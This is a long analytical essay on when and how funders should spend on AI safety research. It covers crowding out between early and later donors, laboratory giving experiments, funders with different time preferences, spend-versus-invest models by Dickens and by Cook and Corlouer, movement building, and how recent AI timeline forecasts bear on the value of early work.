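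However, the keen funder will probably not give 120. If its benefit is 120 times the natural logarithm of the total, its preferred total is 120, and raising the total from 100 to 120 is worth 120 × ln(1.2), or about 22 units. But this would cost it 120 units, because the first 100 only replace the lukewarm funder's money, so it does better by giving nothing and leaving the total at 100. Giving 120 would be worthwhile only if the lukewarm funder's preferred total were below about 44.

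If both funders have to decide at the same time, the only stable outcome is that the keen funder gives 120 and the lukewarm funder gives nothing. A total of 100 isn't stable, because the keen funder would want to add 20, and the lukewarm funder would then want to take some money back.

Giving in turn can therefore lower the total but not raise it. If the lukewarm funder goes first, the keen funder tops the total up to 120, as before. If the keen funder goes first, its only sensible choices are to give 120 or nothing, because smaller gifts mostly replace the lukewarm funder's money and anything above 120 costs more than it is worth.

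### What an early unit is still worth

Even when g is −1, early work can be worth doing. An early gift of 40 units leaves the lukewarm funder with 40 units it would otherwise have given. In Varian's model this money goes to private consumption, but a foundation would probably spend it on another cause. If spending on that cause does 80% as much good per unit, the early gift achieves 80% of what it would have achieved if the lukewarm funder hadn't cut back. People who care about many problems should therefore worry less about crowding out than people who care about only one.

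Others also need time to cut back. In the earlier example with an 18% chance of early AI (S), a fully relevant unit of work done now was worth 0.00180 through S and 0.00082 through later AI (L). If others respond by doing one unit less after the soon period, the benefit in L disappears but the benefit in S remains, so the unit keeps nearly 70% of its value.

Crowding out strengthens the case for work aimed at S over work aimed at L, because people have longer to respond before a late deadline. If each unit of work on L displaces later work worth half as much, while work on S displaces nothing, the median estimates for the model with fixed later work make work on S 6.6 times as valuable as work on L, instead of 3.3 times. That is well above the range between Cotton-Barratt's two models, which gave 0.66 and 3.3.

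One-for-one crowding out also depends on quasi-linear preferences. Suppose instead that a later foundation wants a fifth of all available money, its own budget plus what others have already given, to go to the problem. With a budget of 500 units and no early gift, it gives 100. After an early gift of 40, it wants a total of 108, so it gives 68. The early gift reduces later giving by 32 units, so g is −0.8.

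Early funders usually don't know whether a later funder will appear. If there is a 50% chance that none will, and otherwise each unit of early work reduces later work by a full unit, the average reduction is half a unit.

### How people respond in the laboratory

Gächter and colleagues asked 192 students at the University of Nottingham to play this game in pairs. Each student had 17 tokens to divide between a private account, which paid 50 points a token, and a shared account, which paid both players but paid one of them more. They played 15 rounds, usually with a different partner each time, and earned cash from one round drawn at random.

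The keen player always preferred a total of 15 tokens. In half the sessions the other player preferred a total of 6, which was high enough for the keen player to gain by going first and giving nothing. In the rest, the other player preferred a total of only 2, so the keen player should have given 15 regardless of the order of play.

| Who gives first | Predicted total (preferred totals 15 and 6) | Average total | Predicted total (preferred totals 15 and 2) | Average total |
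|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.30 | 15 | 14.55 |
| Less keen player | 15 | 13.32 | 15 | 14.39 |
| Keen player | 6 | 10.20 | 15 | 14.10 |

The order of giving mattered where Varian's model implied that it should, but the total fell by about 4 tokens instead of the predicted 9. The drop was still about 4 in the last five rounds, when players had more experience: the total averaged 8.45 when the keen player went first and 12.59 when both gave at once.

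Keen players who went first against a partner with a preferred total of 6 gave nearly 8 tokens on average, when they should have given none. This is probably because their partners often refused to make up for very small gifts, even though refusing cost them money. If partners had always done what earned them the most, keen players would have earned 1,340 points by giving nothing and 1,150 by giving 15. But partners gave only about 4 tokens to someone who had given nothing, so free riding earned about 1,190 points, hardly more than giving.

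Gächter and colleagues also estimated g for this game, the change in later contributions with each extra early token. The predicted value was −1, but the estimate was −0.43 when the keen player went first and the partner's preferred total was 6. When the less keen player went first, the estimates were −0.34 and −0.04, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. An extra early token therefore raised the total by more than half a token on average.

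*Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) reports that an earlier experiment by James Andreoni, Paul Brown and Lise Vesterlund (2002) found a similar pattern. In that game, only the second player should have contributed. Players gave less in total when they gave in turn than when they gave at the same time, but second players often punished free riders by giving less.

These results may understate crowding out among funders of existential risk reduction. In the Nottingham game, an early gift displaced less later giving than predicted, partly because it avoided punishment by later givers. A foundation that cares about human survival has little reason to punish an earlier funder by leaving a risk unaddressed. But the results may also overstate crowding out. The students knew exactly what the shared account would pay, so they couldn't learn from early gifts whether it was worth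 supporting, as funders might in real life.

### When early gifts bring in later ones

Fundraisers often announce a large early gift before asking everyone else for money. If Varian's model described their donors well, this would be a mistake. In a field experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley, a university asked for donations towards $3,000 computers. When the letters said that earlier gifts had covered 67% of the cost instead of 10%, later contributions were almost six times as large.

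There are at least two explanations. One is that donors may take a large gift from somebody who has studied a charity as evidence that the charity is good. Later funders who know little about an existential risk might similarly follow a funder whose judgement they trust. Andreoni's explanation is that some projects achieve nothing until contributions reach a minimum. Bracha and colleagues point out that the results of the field experiment fit both explanations, and they tested Andreoni's in the laboratory.

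Their participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh, who also played in pairs. Each unit in a group account paid each player 50 cents if the total reached the minimum. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four cost 70 cents each, and any more cost $1.10 each.

With a minimum of 8 units, a player who funds the whole project alone spends $5.10 and receives only $4, so if each of two players expects the other to give nothing, neither gives. But if one has already given 2 units, the other can supply the remaining 6 for $3.30 and receive $4. Those first 2 units lead to 6 later ones, so g averages +3. A third early unit would save the second player one unit, making g −1 again. Early work on a project can therefore crowd in later work at first, then crowd it out as more early units are added.

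In the experiment, pairs funded 76% of projects with a minimum of 8 when they gave in turn, compared with 40% when they gave at the same time. Average contributions were about the same in both cases. Giving in turn mainly helped players coordinate, so they wasted less money on projects that fell short of the minimum.

A lower minimum of 6 units gave a different result. Players contributed about 4.1 units each when they gave at the same time, but only 3.2 when they gave in turn. Bracha and colleagues suspect that players who couldn't see their partner's gift often gave extra in case the partner gave nothing. Players who could see it didn't need to do this. Players funded more than 80% of projects under both arrangements.

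With no minimum, the most profitable contribution was 3 units whatever the partner did, so g should have been zero. But contributions were about 20% higher when players gave in turn. When the first player gave between 3 and 7 units, each extra unit led the second player to give about 0.29 units more.

People in both experiments responded to early gifts more generously than self-interest would suggest. Where self-interest would have made g −1, the largest estimate of crowding out was −0.43, and where it would have made g zero, the estimate was slightly positive. This makes full crowding out an unlikely default, though we can't infer what g is for a foundation over twenty years from two experiments with students playing for small sums.

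The coordination effect probably applies better to projects with a known cost than to open-ended research. A donor can see, for example, that a new research institute needs another $6 million before it can open. In AI safety, nobody knows how many more researcher-years are needed, so later funders can't tell from an early contribution that the work is close to finished.

### Funders with different patience

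Funders can also respond by changing when they give. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) studies two funders who each have a fixed budget for the same public good and choose only when to spend it. Unspent money earns interest. One funder is impatient, meaning it gives less weight to future benefits.

In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder does all the early spending, and the patient funder starts only when the impatient funder's money runs out. This happens even if the two differ only slightly in patience. If both spent money in the same two years, the patient funder could gain by moving money to the later year, and the impatient funder could gain by moving money to the earlier one. They would keep doing this until their spending no longer overlapped.

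In the special case where the benefit each year depends on the logarithm of that year's spending, the formula for the date of the switch is fairly simple. If both funders commit to their plans at the same time, it is

T = ln(1 + b · d_I/d_P) / d_I

where d_I and d_P are the discount rates of the impatient and patient funders, and b is the impatient funder's budget divided by the patient funder's. If the impatient funder can commit first, we have to multiply b by e^(d_P/d_I − 1). This is less than 1, so the switch comes sooner.

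For example, suppose the budgets are equal and the discount rates are 4% and 1% a year. These figures are an illustration.

| | Impatient funder's initial spending, as a share of the starting budget per year | Date when the patient funder takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No patient funder | 4.0% | never |
| Both commit at once | 5.0% | after 40 years |
| Impatient funder commits first | 6.1% | after 27 years |

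The impatient funder gains by committing first. It can spend faster because it knows the patient funder will still want to support the cause after the impatient funder's money runs out. In this example, spending on the problem falls by about half when the patient funder takes over. Trammell shows that the impatient funder has the same advantage when both funders can watch each other and change their plans as they go.

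Each funder still spends its whole budget, so after allowing for interest, one funder's money changes when the other gives but not how much. The timing can matter a great deal if there is a deadline. In the example, an impatient funder who commits first has spent 84% of its budget after 20 years, in present-value terms, compared with 55% if there were no patient funder. The patient funder has spent nothing, so all of its money would be too late if the deadline came then. Trammell's main model has no deadline, and funders who expected one would plan differently.

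Trammell argues that patient funders needn't be the first to spend on preventing human extinction, even though its effects are permanent. A foundation that waits can invest its money and spend more later. If the larger sum would reduce the risk by more, a patient funder may prefer to wait, while an impatient one cares more about the protection lost in the meantime. If spending now would reduce the risk by at least as much as spending the larger sum later, both prefer to spend now.

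That argument assumes that spending at a given date reduces only the risk at that date. It fits guarding against an asteroid or a pandemic each year better than it fits research that builds up towards one deadline. Trammell's proof of the division between early and late spending in this more general setting also covers only funders who commit to their plans at the same time.

Even in the main model, two funders who can watch each other's spending could agree on a joint schedule that both prefer, and each could enforce it by threatening to return to the original division. The model assumes that each funder knows how patient the other is. If the impatient funder doubted that the patient funder's money would ever arrive, they would have no reason to spend faster because of it.

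Patience seems to vary among people who fund this kind of work. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruists in which 377 people answered a question about patience. Of these, 44% gave future benefits the same weight as present ones, and 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year simply for being in the future.

### Misjudged progress, false alarms and established researchers

In Varian's model, the second funder knows how much others have contributed. In practice, people have to judge how much progress a field has made, and visible successes may lead them to think the problem is nearly solved. Suppose early researchers do 20 units of useful work, but their announcements convince a later funder that they have done 40. If the funder wants a total of 100 units, they fund 60 more, and the real total is only 80. Without the early work, they would have funded all 100, so each early unit has removed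 two later ones and the problem receives less work overall.

Badly aimed work can cause the same harm. If a year of early work has a relevance of 0.3 and leads a funder to cancel a fully relevant year later, the total falls by the equivalent of 0.7 fully relevant years. This can happen when funders count the years of work on a problem without checking what was achieved. Researchers can make it less likely by saying plainly which parts of the problem remain unsolved.

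A warning that appears to have been wrong could also put people off, and Cotton-Barratt worries that prominent work on S could have this effect. With the values from the earlier example, such work would do more harm than good only if each unit prevented more than about 2.2 units of later work on L. An effect that large seems unlikely for a technical research project that few outsiders notice, but more plausible for a public campaign that names a date for the arrival of dangerous AI.

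Successful researchers might deter newcomers even if everybody still thinks the problem is important. If the same few people review most papers and grant applications, a student with a different approach may expect to do better in another field. The established researchers' own students could outnumber the outsiders who stay away, in which case g would still be positive. But a field whose members all take the same approach is more likely to miss the right one, especially when the deadline is distant and nobody yet knows what will be useful. An early funder could guard against this by supporting several rival groups, though progress might be slower at first if one group is clearly the best.

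## When should a funder spend if spending now changes what can be done later?

A foundation with an endowment has to plan many years of spending at once, and each dollar it spends today leaves less for later work because that dollar can no longer earn a return. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar becomes $2.65 in twenty years. If real salaries stay the same, a foundation that funds one year of research now gives up more than two and a half years of research then. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the deadline and on how much the early research helps later work.

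### Spending or investing

Michael Dickens built a simple model of this choice in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He treats all AI safety funders as a single donor with a fixed amount of money. Once a decade, the donor decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The donor doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe, and Dickens describes both with bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If the donor has paid for enough research when AI arrives, the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money left over. If not, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

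| Median date of advanced AI | Recommended spending, as a share of remaining money |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AI still hasn't arrived |
| Around 2050 | 3% a year at its peak |
| In 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

These rates are low partly because the donor values money left over after AI arrives. In an earlier draft of the model, leftover money had no value, and the donor spent a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything at once. So the top rate of 5% doesn't apply to a funder that cares only about AI risk.

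Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which he calls unrealistic. The assumption favours waiting, because a donor who has saved for decades can spend a fortune in one decade without waste. In the model, research doesn't attract other donors or make later research cheaper.

A simpler calculation shows how the growth of money competes with the risk of an early deadline. Suppose a funder does all the work on a problem, returns are logarithmic, and there is again an 18% chance of early AI (S) and an 82% chance of later AI (L). Money left after the soon period grows by a factor G before the funder spends it. The funder does best by spending this share of its money in the soon period:

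share = 0.18 × G/(G − 1)

If money doubles, the share to spend in the soon period is 36%. The share falls to about 23% if money grows fivefold and to 18.5% if it grows fortyfold. However fast money grows, the share never falls below the 18% chance of an early deadline, because with logarithmic returns the first units of work are too valuable to go without. If money grows by less than about 22% in total, the funder should spend everything in the soon period.

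### Recruiting first and researching later

A commenter asked Dickens what would change if the scarce resource were people, which seemed to the commenter a tighter limit than money. People can't save their labour, but they can use it to bring in more people, which is called capacity building. Dickens replied that the same model could describe this with different numbers. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would probably need, that capacity building had a return of 20%, and that the median date for advanced AI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan in the model was to put all labour into capacity building until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

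If the median date for AI's arrival is 2050, AI has an even chance of arriving before anyone following this plan has done any research. This risk is acceptable in the model because the present workforce is so much smaller than the problem probably needs that its research would rarely be enough. A workforce growing 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold.

With logarithmic returns, by contrast, the formula above puts about half of the labour into research from the start if there is an even chance of an early deadline and the workforce can grow a hundredfold. The advice to recruit first therefore depends on knowing roughly how hard the problem is, as well as on fast growth.

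In this first version, people who do research in one decade are gone in the next. Dickens tried a variant in which research labour shrinks by only 3% a year, as people retire or quit. The best plan in the model was still to do only capacity building for three decades, then about 30% research in each decade from 2050 to 2080, and then almost only capacity building for the rest of time. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and the final phase looks strange.

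The extension also leaves out several things that matter over thirty years. A 20% annual return would multiply the workforce by more than 200 over that period, but the effective altruism movement's early growth didn't last nearly that long. In the model, capacity building costs the same whether or not anyone does research, but a field with no researchers has nobody to train its recruits and few results to attract them. The model also leaves out any long series of steps that researchers must do in order. On the other hand, it treats early research as fully relevant, and allowing for nearsightedness would strengthen the case for recruiting first.

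### Money, research and influence

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over the people who develop AI. Research here includes trained researchers as well as technical knowledge. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier ones, the three stocks change over time as follows:

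Money: dM/dt = i · M − x_R − x_I

Research: dR/dt = x_R^k · R^α + λ · R

Influence: dI/dt = x_I^k′ · I^α′ · c + λ′ · I

The funder's money, M, grows at a rate i and falls with yearly spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I. The exponents k and k′ determine how much extra spending in one year adds to research and influence. Cook's estimate for research is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research that year. If nothing else changes, ten years at $10 million a year produce about five times as much research as a single year at $100 million. This funder therefore can't wait and then spend a large sum efficiently, as Dickens's donor can.

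The λ terms describe how fast research and influence decay. Cook estimates that research loses 3% a year, as some of it becomes irrelevant, and that influence loses 25% a year, which halves it in less than three years. The factor c is the influence that a given amount of spending buys. He thinks c had fallen to 60% of its 2015 level by 2022 and will eventually fall to 2%, as more groups compete for AI developers' attention.

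The exponent α describes how the existing stock of research affects the cost of adding to it. If α is positive, research gets cheaper as the stock grows, perhaps because researchers have split the problem into parts that many people can work on. If α is negative, research gets more expensive, perhaps because progress depends on a few questions that only a few people can answer, or because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

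This exponent is closely related to the two models that Cotton-Barratt compared. If we hold spending fixed and ignore decay, the research equation implies that one extra unit of research today becomes

(final stock / present stock)^α

units by the deadline. Suppose the stock grows sixteenfold. If α is 0, the extra unit is still one unit, as when later work is fixed. If α is 1, it becomes 16, which is the full proportional growth of Cotton-Barratt's second model. If α is 0.5, it becomes 4, and if α is −0.5, it shrinks to a quarter of a unit. Nobody need work longer hours for this to happen, since α can act entirely through how much each later dollar achieves.

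For research, Cook sets α at 0, with a 90% range from −1.5 (severe crowding out) to 1 (full feedback), because he can't tell which effects are stronger. For influence, he sets it at 0.3 because a good reputation makes it easier to gain more trust.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, and the chance of success if AI arrives at a given date is

1 / (1 + e^(−l · (preparedness − threshold)))

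(The article omits the inverse here and puts a minus sign before λ′, which would make influence grow instead of decay.) This curve is S-shaped, so returns rise before they fall, as they do when a problem needs a minimum amount of work. The constant l sets its steepness. The funder chooses its spending to maximise the chance of success, averaged over all possible dates and discounted by 2% a year. The discount is mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

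### Between 5% and 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. If AI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Each cell gives the average share of the funder's money that it should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain over spending 4% every year.

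| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 38% | 18%; gain 18% | 15%; gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39% | 12%; gain 15% | 10%; gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12% | 8%; gain 6% | 5–6.5%; gain 2% |

The best schedule found is usually 5–15% better than spending exactly what the funder's money earns. These gains are proportional, so a gain of 15% could mean that the chance of success rises from 20% to 23%. They are minimum gains within the model, because the numerical method may miss a better schedule. The people funding this work were then spending an estimated 3% a year at most.

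As the two ends of the table show, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AI will probably arrive soon, but slower spending if it will probably arrive late. This follows from the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades ahead can save until it has enough to reach the steep part, while a funder with eight years has to start spending immediately to get there.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each estimate, "sometimes no more". A month later he added runs that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. In those runs, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, and allowing for some last-minute spending probably lowered the rates. But a funder who is unsure of the inputs should probably give these figures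 more weight than the 35%, which applies only if the problem is hard and the median date is early.

### What changes the recommended rate

In the sensitivity runs, the funder should spend faster if the discount rate is higher, if its money grows faster, or if large yearly budgets are less wasteful. It should also spend fast if research can't replace influence, because influence is scarcer in Cook's estimates. If research can replace influence completely, almost all the money should go to research.

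The best schedule also depends on the size of the endowment. A funder with ten times as much money spends a much larger share each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while one with a tenth as much saves. Ten percent more money raises the value of the best schedule by 4.7%, and ten times as much roughly doubles it.

The runs for α are harder to explain. Setting α to 0.5 makes research cheaper as it accumulates and, as expected, raises early spending. But setting it to −0.5 also raises early spending, even though an early unit then loses most of its value by the deadline. Cook and Corlouer found this surprising and left it for later work.

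Changing α also changes what research costs today, which may partly explain the result. If the present stock is 25 units, raising α from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the research that this year's money buys by five, and lowering it from 0 to −0.5 divides it by five. So the runs differ in today's price as well as in later prices. A cleaner test would hold today's price fixed and let α affect only later prices. Until someone does that, the result is weak evidence that highly serial research calls for early spending.

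A similar problem affects the runs with a fire alarm, a final period in which everyone knows that AI is close. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months improved the result by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year improved it by 56%. Both also raised spending before the alarm. But Cook uses a research exponent of 0.05 during the alarm and 0.3 before it. Counting money in thousands of dollars instead of millions would multiply research by 1.4 during the alarm and by 7.9 before it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. The main results avoid this problem because they assume no alarm.

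### The fortune that disappeared

The inputs describe October 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. Using estimates from 6 October, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion within the effective altruism community. This included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, a founder of FTX, whose fortune collapsed with the company the following month. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about 15% of the total would go to AI risk and rounded this down to a starting budget of $4 billion.

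Without Bankman-Fried's money, the total would have been $15.3 billion, and 15% of that is $2.3 billion. The growth rate changes even more. They estimated that the community's money had grown by 21% a year from $10 billion in 2015, and used 20% as the current rate, falling to 8.5% over the following decade. Without his money, growth over the seven years from 2015 was only about 6% a year. That is close to the 5% used in their "highly pessimistic" run, where the recommended spending was slower than in the main run but still faster than funders were spending at the time.

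Their model can't represent a collapse like this, or the arrival of a new billionaire, because the funder's money grows smoothly in proportion to its current size. The endowment can shrink in their random runs, however. They also tried adding a steady flow of new funders and doubted that it would change the recommendations much.

### Research that other people pay for

Cook and Corlouer expect their model's biggest weakness to be its treatment of research done by others, especially for people who think advanced AI is far away. In the model, only the funder's own spending adds new research. They suggest three ways to include outside research. The funder's stock of research could grow by itself, which would make outsiders' work proportional to the funder's own, much as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. The model could include a separate stream of outside research that doesn't respond to the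 funder's choices, which matches the earlier assumption that later work is fixed. Or it could use a higher discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first.

They argue that the omission matters less than it seems. If others do little research, the funder can ignore it, and if they do a great deal, the funder's schedule makes no difference. To check this, suppose a funder has 100 units to spend and can double whatever it saves until after the soon period. Other people's work is fixed, and the chances of S and L are still 18% and 82%. With the earlier box of difficulties from 1 to 1,000,000 units, the gains in the chance of success, in percentage points, are:

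| Others' work in S and L | Spend everything now | Save everything | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 units | 20.2 | 18.1 | 37% |
| 100 and 1,000 units | 1.47 | 1.08 | 100% |
| 10,000 and 100,000 units | 0.019 | 0.012 | 100% |

When others do a lot of work on the problem, the funder's choice of schedule changes the chance of success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the claim is true in that sense. But the funder's money can add at most two hundredths of a point on any schedule, and spending it now achieves about 60% more than saving it. For a foundation choosing between causes, what matters is how much each dollar achieves, and the schedule affects that more when others do a lot.

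Outside research can also reverse the advice, which a model that leaves it out can't show. In this example, a small funder should spend now if L will receive more than about 4.6 times as much work as S, and save if L will receive less. The funder should therefore spend now under the median estimate from 2015, a ratio of 10, but save everything under the lowest, 1.4.

The third possibility is that the funder's own spending changes how much others do. Cook and Corlouer mention this only in passing, when they suggest the challenge might be to move the world from little outside research to a lot. If that is achievable, the best early grants could be those that attract other researchers and funders, even if they produce little research themselves. The model has no term for this effect, and it has only one funder, so it can't represent funders who react to each other.

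### How long should a movement keep growing?

Cook and Corlouer built a second model, which is closer to the choice between capacity building and direct work. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and uses it up to do work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. They assume that the stock grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The funder should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year for now if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030.

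Like Dickens's advice to do no research before 2050, this favours delaying research, though less strongly. It also seems to conflict with the main model's recommendation of 10–18% for the easy and medium cases with a median date of 2040 or 2050. The figures aren't directly comparable, because training a researcher counts as spending in the main model and as growth in the second. A funder could follow both by spending heavily on training and lightly on work that will soon be out of date.

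In every run of the second model, direct work peaks after the most likely date for AI, because growth can outweigh the danger of being late. Suppose a movement grows by 20% a year and AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If the value of direct work is proportional to its amount, waiting one more year multiplies the expected value by 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14. The same calculation applies every year, so it always favours waiting longer.

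*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020), an early draft about movements in general, describes a trap. Building the movement for one more year and then switching to direct work may always look better than switching now, but a movement that never switches achieves nothing. Sempere follows earlier philosophers in suggesting that such a movement should decide in advance to build for a large but finite number of years and then switch. A movement working on AI risk faces this trap only if its growth stays above the yearly chance of a deadline and returns don't diminish. Slower growth, a rising chance of AI or logarithmic returns would each give it a reason to start direct work.

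More often, his model gives a milder result, in which the number of members doing direct work rises but their share of the movement falls towards zero in the long run. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme. The fall can take a very long time, though. In his simulations, the share of members working on movement building levels off at only about 0.5%, and most of the others earn money for the movement.

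*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021), a later version, gives more weight to limits on recruitment. In this version, members leave or die, and recruiting has diminishing returns. A patient movement then approaches a constant size, with constant shares of its members doing direct work and recruiting. Spending on both activities keeps growing, but at different rates, so one eventually receives almost all the money. Which one depends on whether money replaces labour more easily in recruiting or in direct work.

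Neither result transfers easily to a risk with a deadline. Sempere and Trammell acknowledge that their model leaves out movements that can noticeably lower existential risk and research that makes later work more efficient, which are two of the main reasons to do early work on AI safety. The distinction between people and money as resources does carry over. A funder can't assume that money it saves will buy experienced researchers later. *Movement building and investing to give later* makes this point by treating movement growth as a resource that compounds separately from money.

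In a note that doesn't formally model spending, Forethought applies this distinction to AI. It suggests that both money and direct work probably do most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Within that range, people who can already do useful work have more effect if automation comes sooner, while funders have more effect if it comes later. Training researchers and starting organisations takes time, so much of the money would go unused if automation came very soon. With more time, a funder might also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

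### Giving before larger funders arrive

The timing of small grants matters more because much more money may be coming. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, puts spending on AI safety at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and says billions in shares of AI companies will soon become available. If everyone's yearly spending rose tenfold, one more dollar would buy only a fifth as much research that year, using Cook's exponent of 0.3. A donor who expects this has a reason to give before the money arrives, unless the extra money also makes new projects possible.

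A 2026 post, *we need unhobbled donors*, adds that early grants affect what later grants can achieve. Large new funders will take time to hire staff and find projects, so at first they will mostly choose among existing organisations. A donor who helps start an organisation now may therefore influence much larger grants in two or three years. The author, who works on communications, policy and field-building in AI safety, is confident that donors should give sooner but less confident about the size of the benefit.

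An early grant could help start an organisation that later attracts a large funder's money without increasing the total amount of later work. If the funder was going to give $50 million to AI safety anyway, the gain is only the difference in value between funding the new organisation and funding the next best one. If the money would otherwise have stayed in an endowment until too late, or gone to another cause, the early grant has brought in $50 million of work. A small donor should therefore ask what large funders would do if the new organisation didn't exist.

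## What do the models say about AI risk with present estimates?

Cotton-Barratt, Ord, Dickens, and Cook and Corlouer all use AI as their main example, but most of their figures are based on forecasts that are now years old. In Cotton-Barratt's report, the soon period (S) ends in 2035 and the later period (L) ends in 2085, so more than half of the soon period has already passed. Even so, several forecasters now put the probability of early AI well above the 2015 median of 18%.

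### Forecasts of different events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at forecasting. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

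If we spread the experts' probability evenly between these dates, about 17% falls before 2035 and 72% between 2035 and 2085. This makes p(S)/p(L) about 0.24, almost the same as the 2015 median of 0.22.

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which is more like the deadline in the models. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that such milestones are vague. Ord agreed, but replied that he wants to know when people's work on AI must have had its effect, for example when they need to have solved alignment. A more precise milestone would not answer that question.

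He gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, a median of 2038, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Spreading the probability evenly, as before, puts about 37% before 2035 and 34% between 2035 and 2085, a ratio of 1.1. But his curve has more of the later probability soon after 2038, so 0.8 may be a more accurate ratio.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to what Cotton-Barratt had in mind. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. TED-AI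 comes later, so these aren't probabilities of S. He limits the gap between the two milestones to five years or less in half of his simulations, so his figures imply at least a 30% chance of TED-AI by January 2035.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expects it sooner. Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The first two terms end before 2035, so the forecast gives at least a 63% chance of TED-AI before that year.

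On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph in the same essay. The table leaves Metaculus out because we can't work out from an average how much probability falls in L. The other rows combine 2026 forecasts with the 2015 medians for everything else, and the conversions are rough illustrations.

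| Forecast | Event | p(S)/p(L) | v(S)/v(L) if later work is fixed | v(S)/v(L) if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Halstead | TED-AI | at least 0.43 | at least 6.4 | at least 1.3 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 to 16 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | at least 1.7 | at least 25 | at least 5 |

### When both models favour early AI

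The second model multiplies the likelihood ratio p(S)/p(L) by 3, so it favours S when the ratio exceeds one third, which means a chance of S above 25%, given that one of the two scenarios occurs. The first model multiplies the ratio by 15, so it favours S when that chance exceeds about 6%. Both models favour S above 25%, and between 6% and 25% the ranking depends on whether later work is fixed.

Only the expert panel's figure, about 19%, is still below the threshold, and not by much. If the panel's 25% date were 2036 instead of 2039, S would also come out ahead in the second model. The deadline for safety work could easily come three years before most of a panel agrees that AGI exists, because an AI system might become dangerous before it can do every office job at a reasonable price.

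The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours. This result covers only software and doesn't show that the panel was wrong, but it means that most of the predicted improvement happened in the first half of the year.

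The AI Futures forecasts may instead be too early, because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and governments or companies might slow it down. A slowdown would have to move about 60% of Kokotajlo's 63% probability past 2035 to bring it below the threshold. For Halstead's 30%, moving a sixth would be enough, though 30% is only a lower bound.

Forecasts also change quickly. According to FutureSearch (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. Reorganising a field every time forecasts change would be unwise.

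The one-third threshold assumes that feedback is equally strong in both scenarios, which becomes harder to believe as 2035 approaches. Suppose it is too late for work on S to attract anybody, while work on L gets full feedback. With the totals of 5 and 50 units from the earlier example, S would have to be more than 2.2 times as likely as L, a chance of about 69%, to justify working on it first. The expert panel's and Ord's estimates are both well below that.

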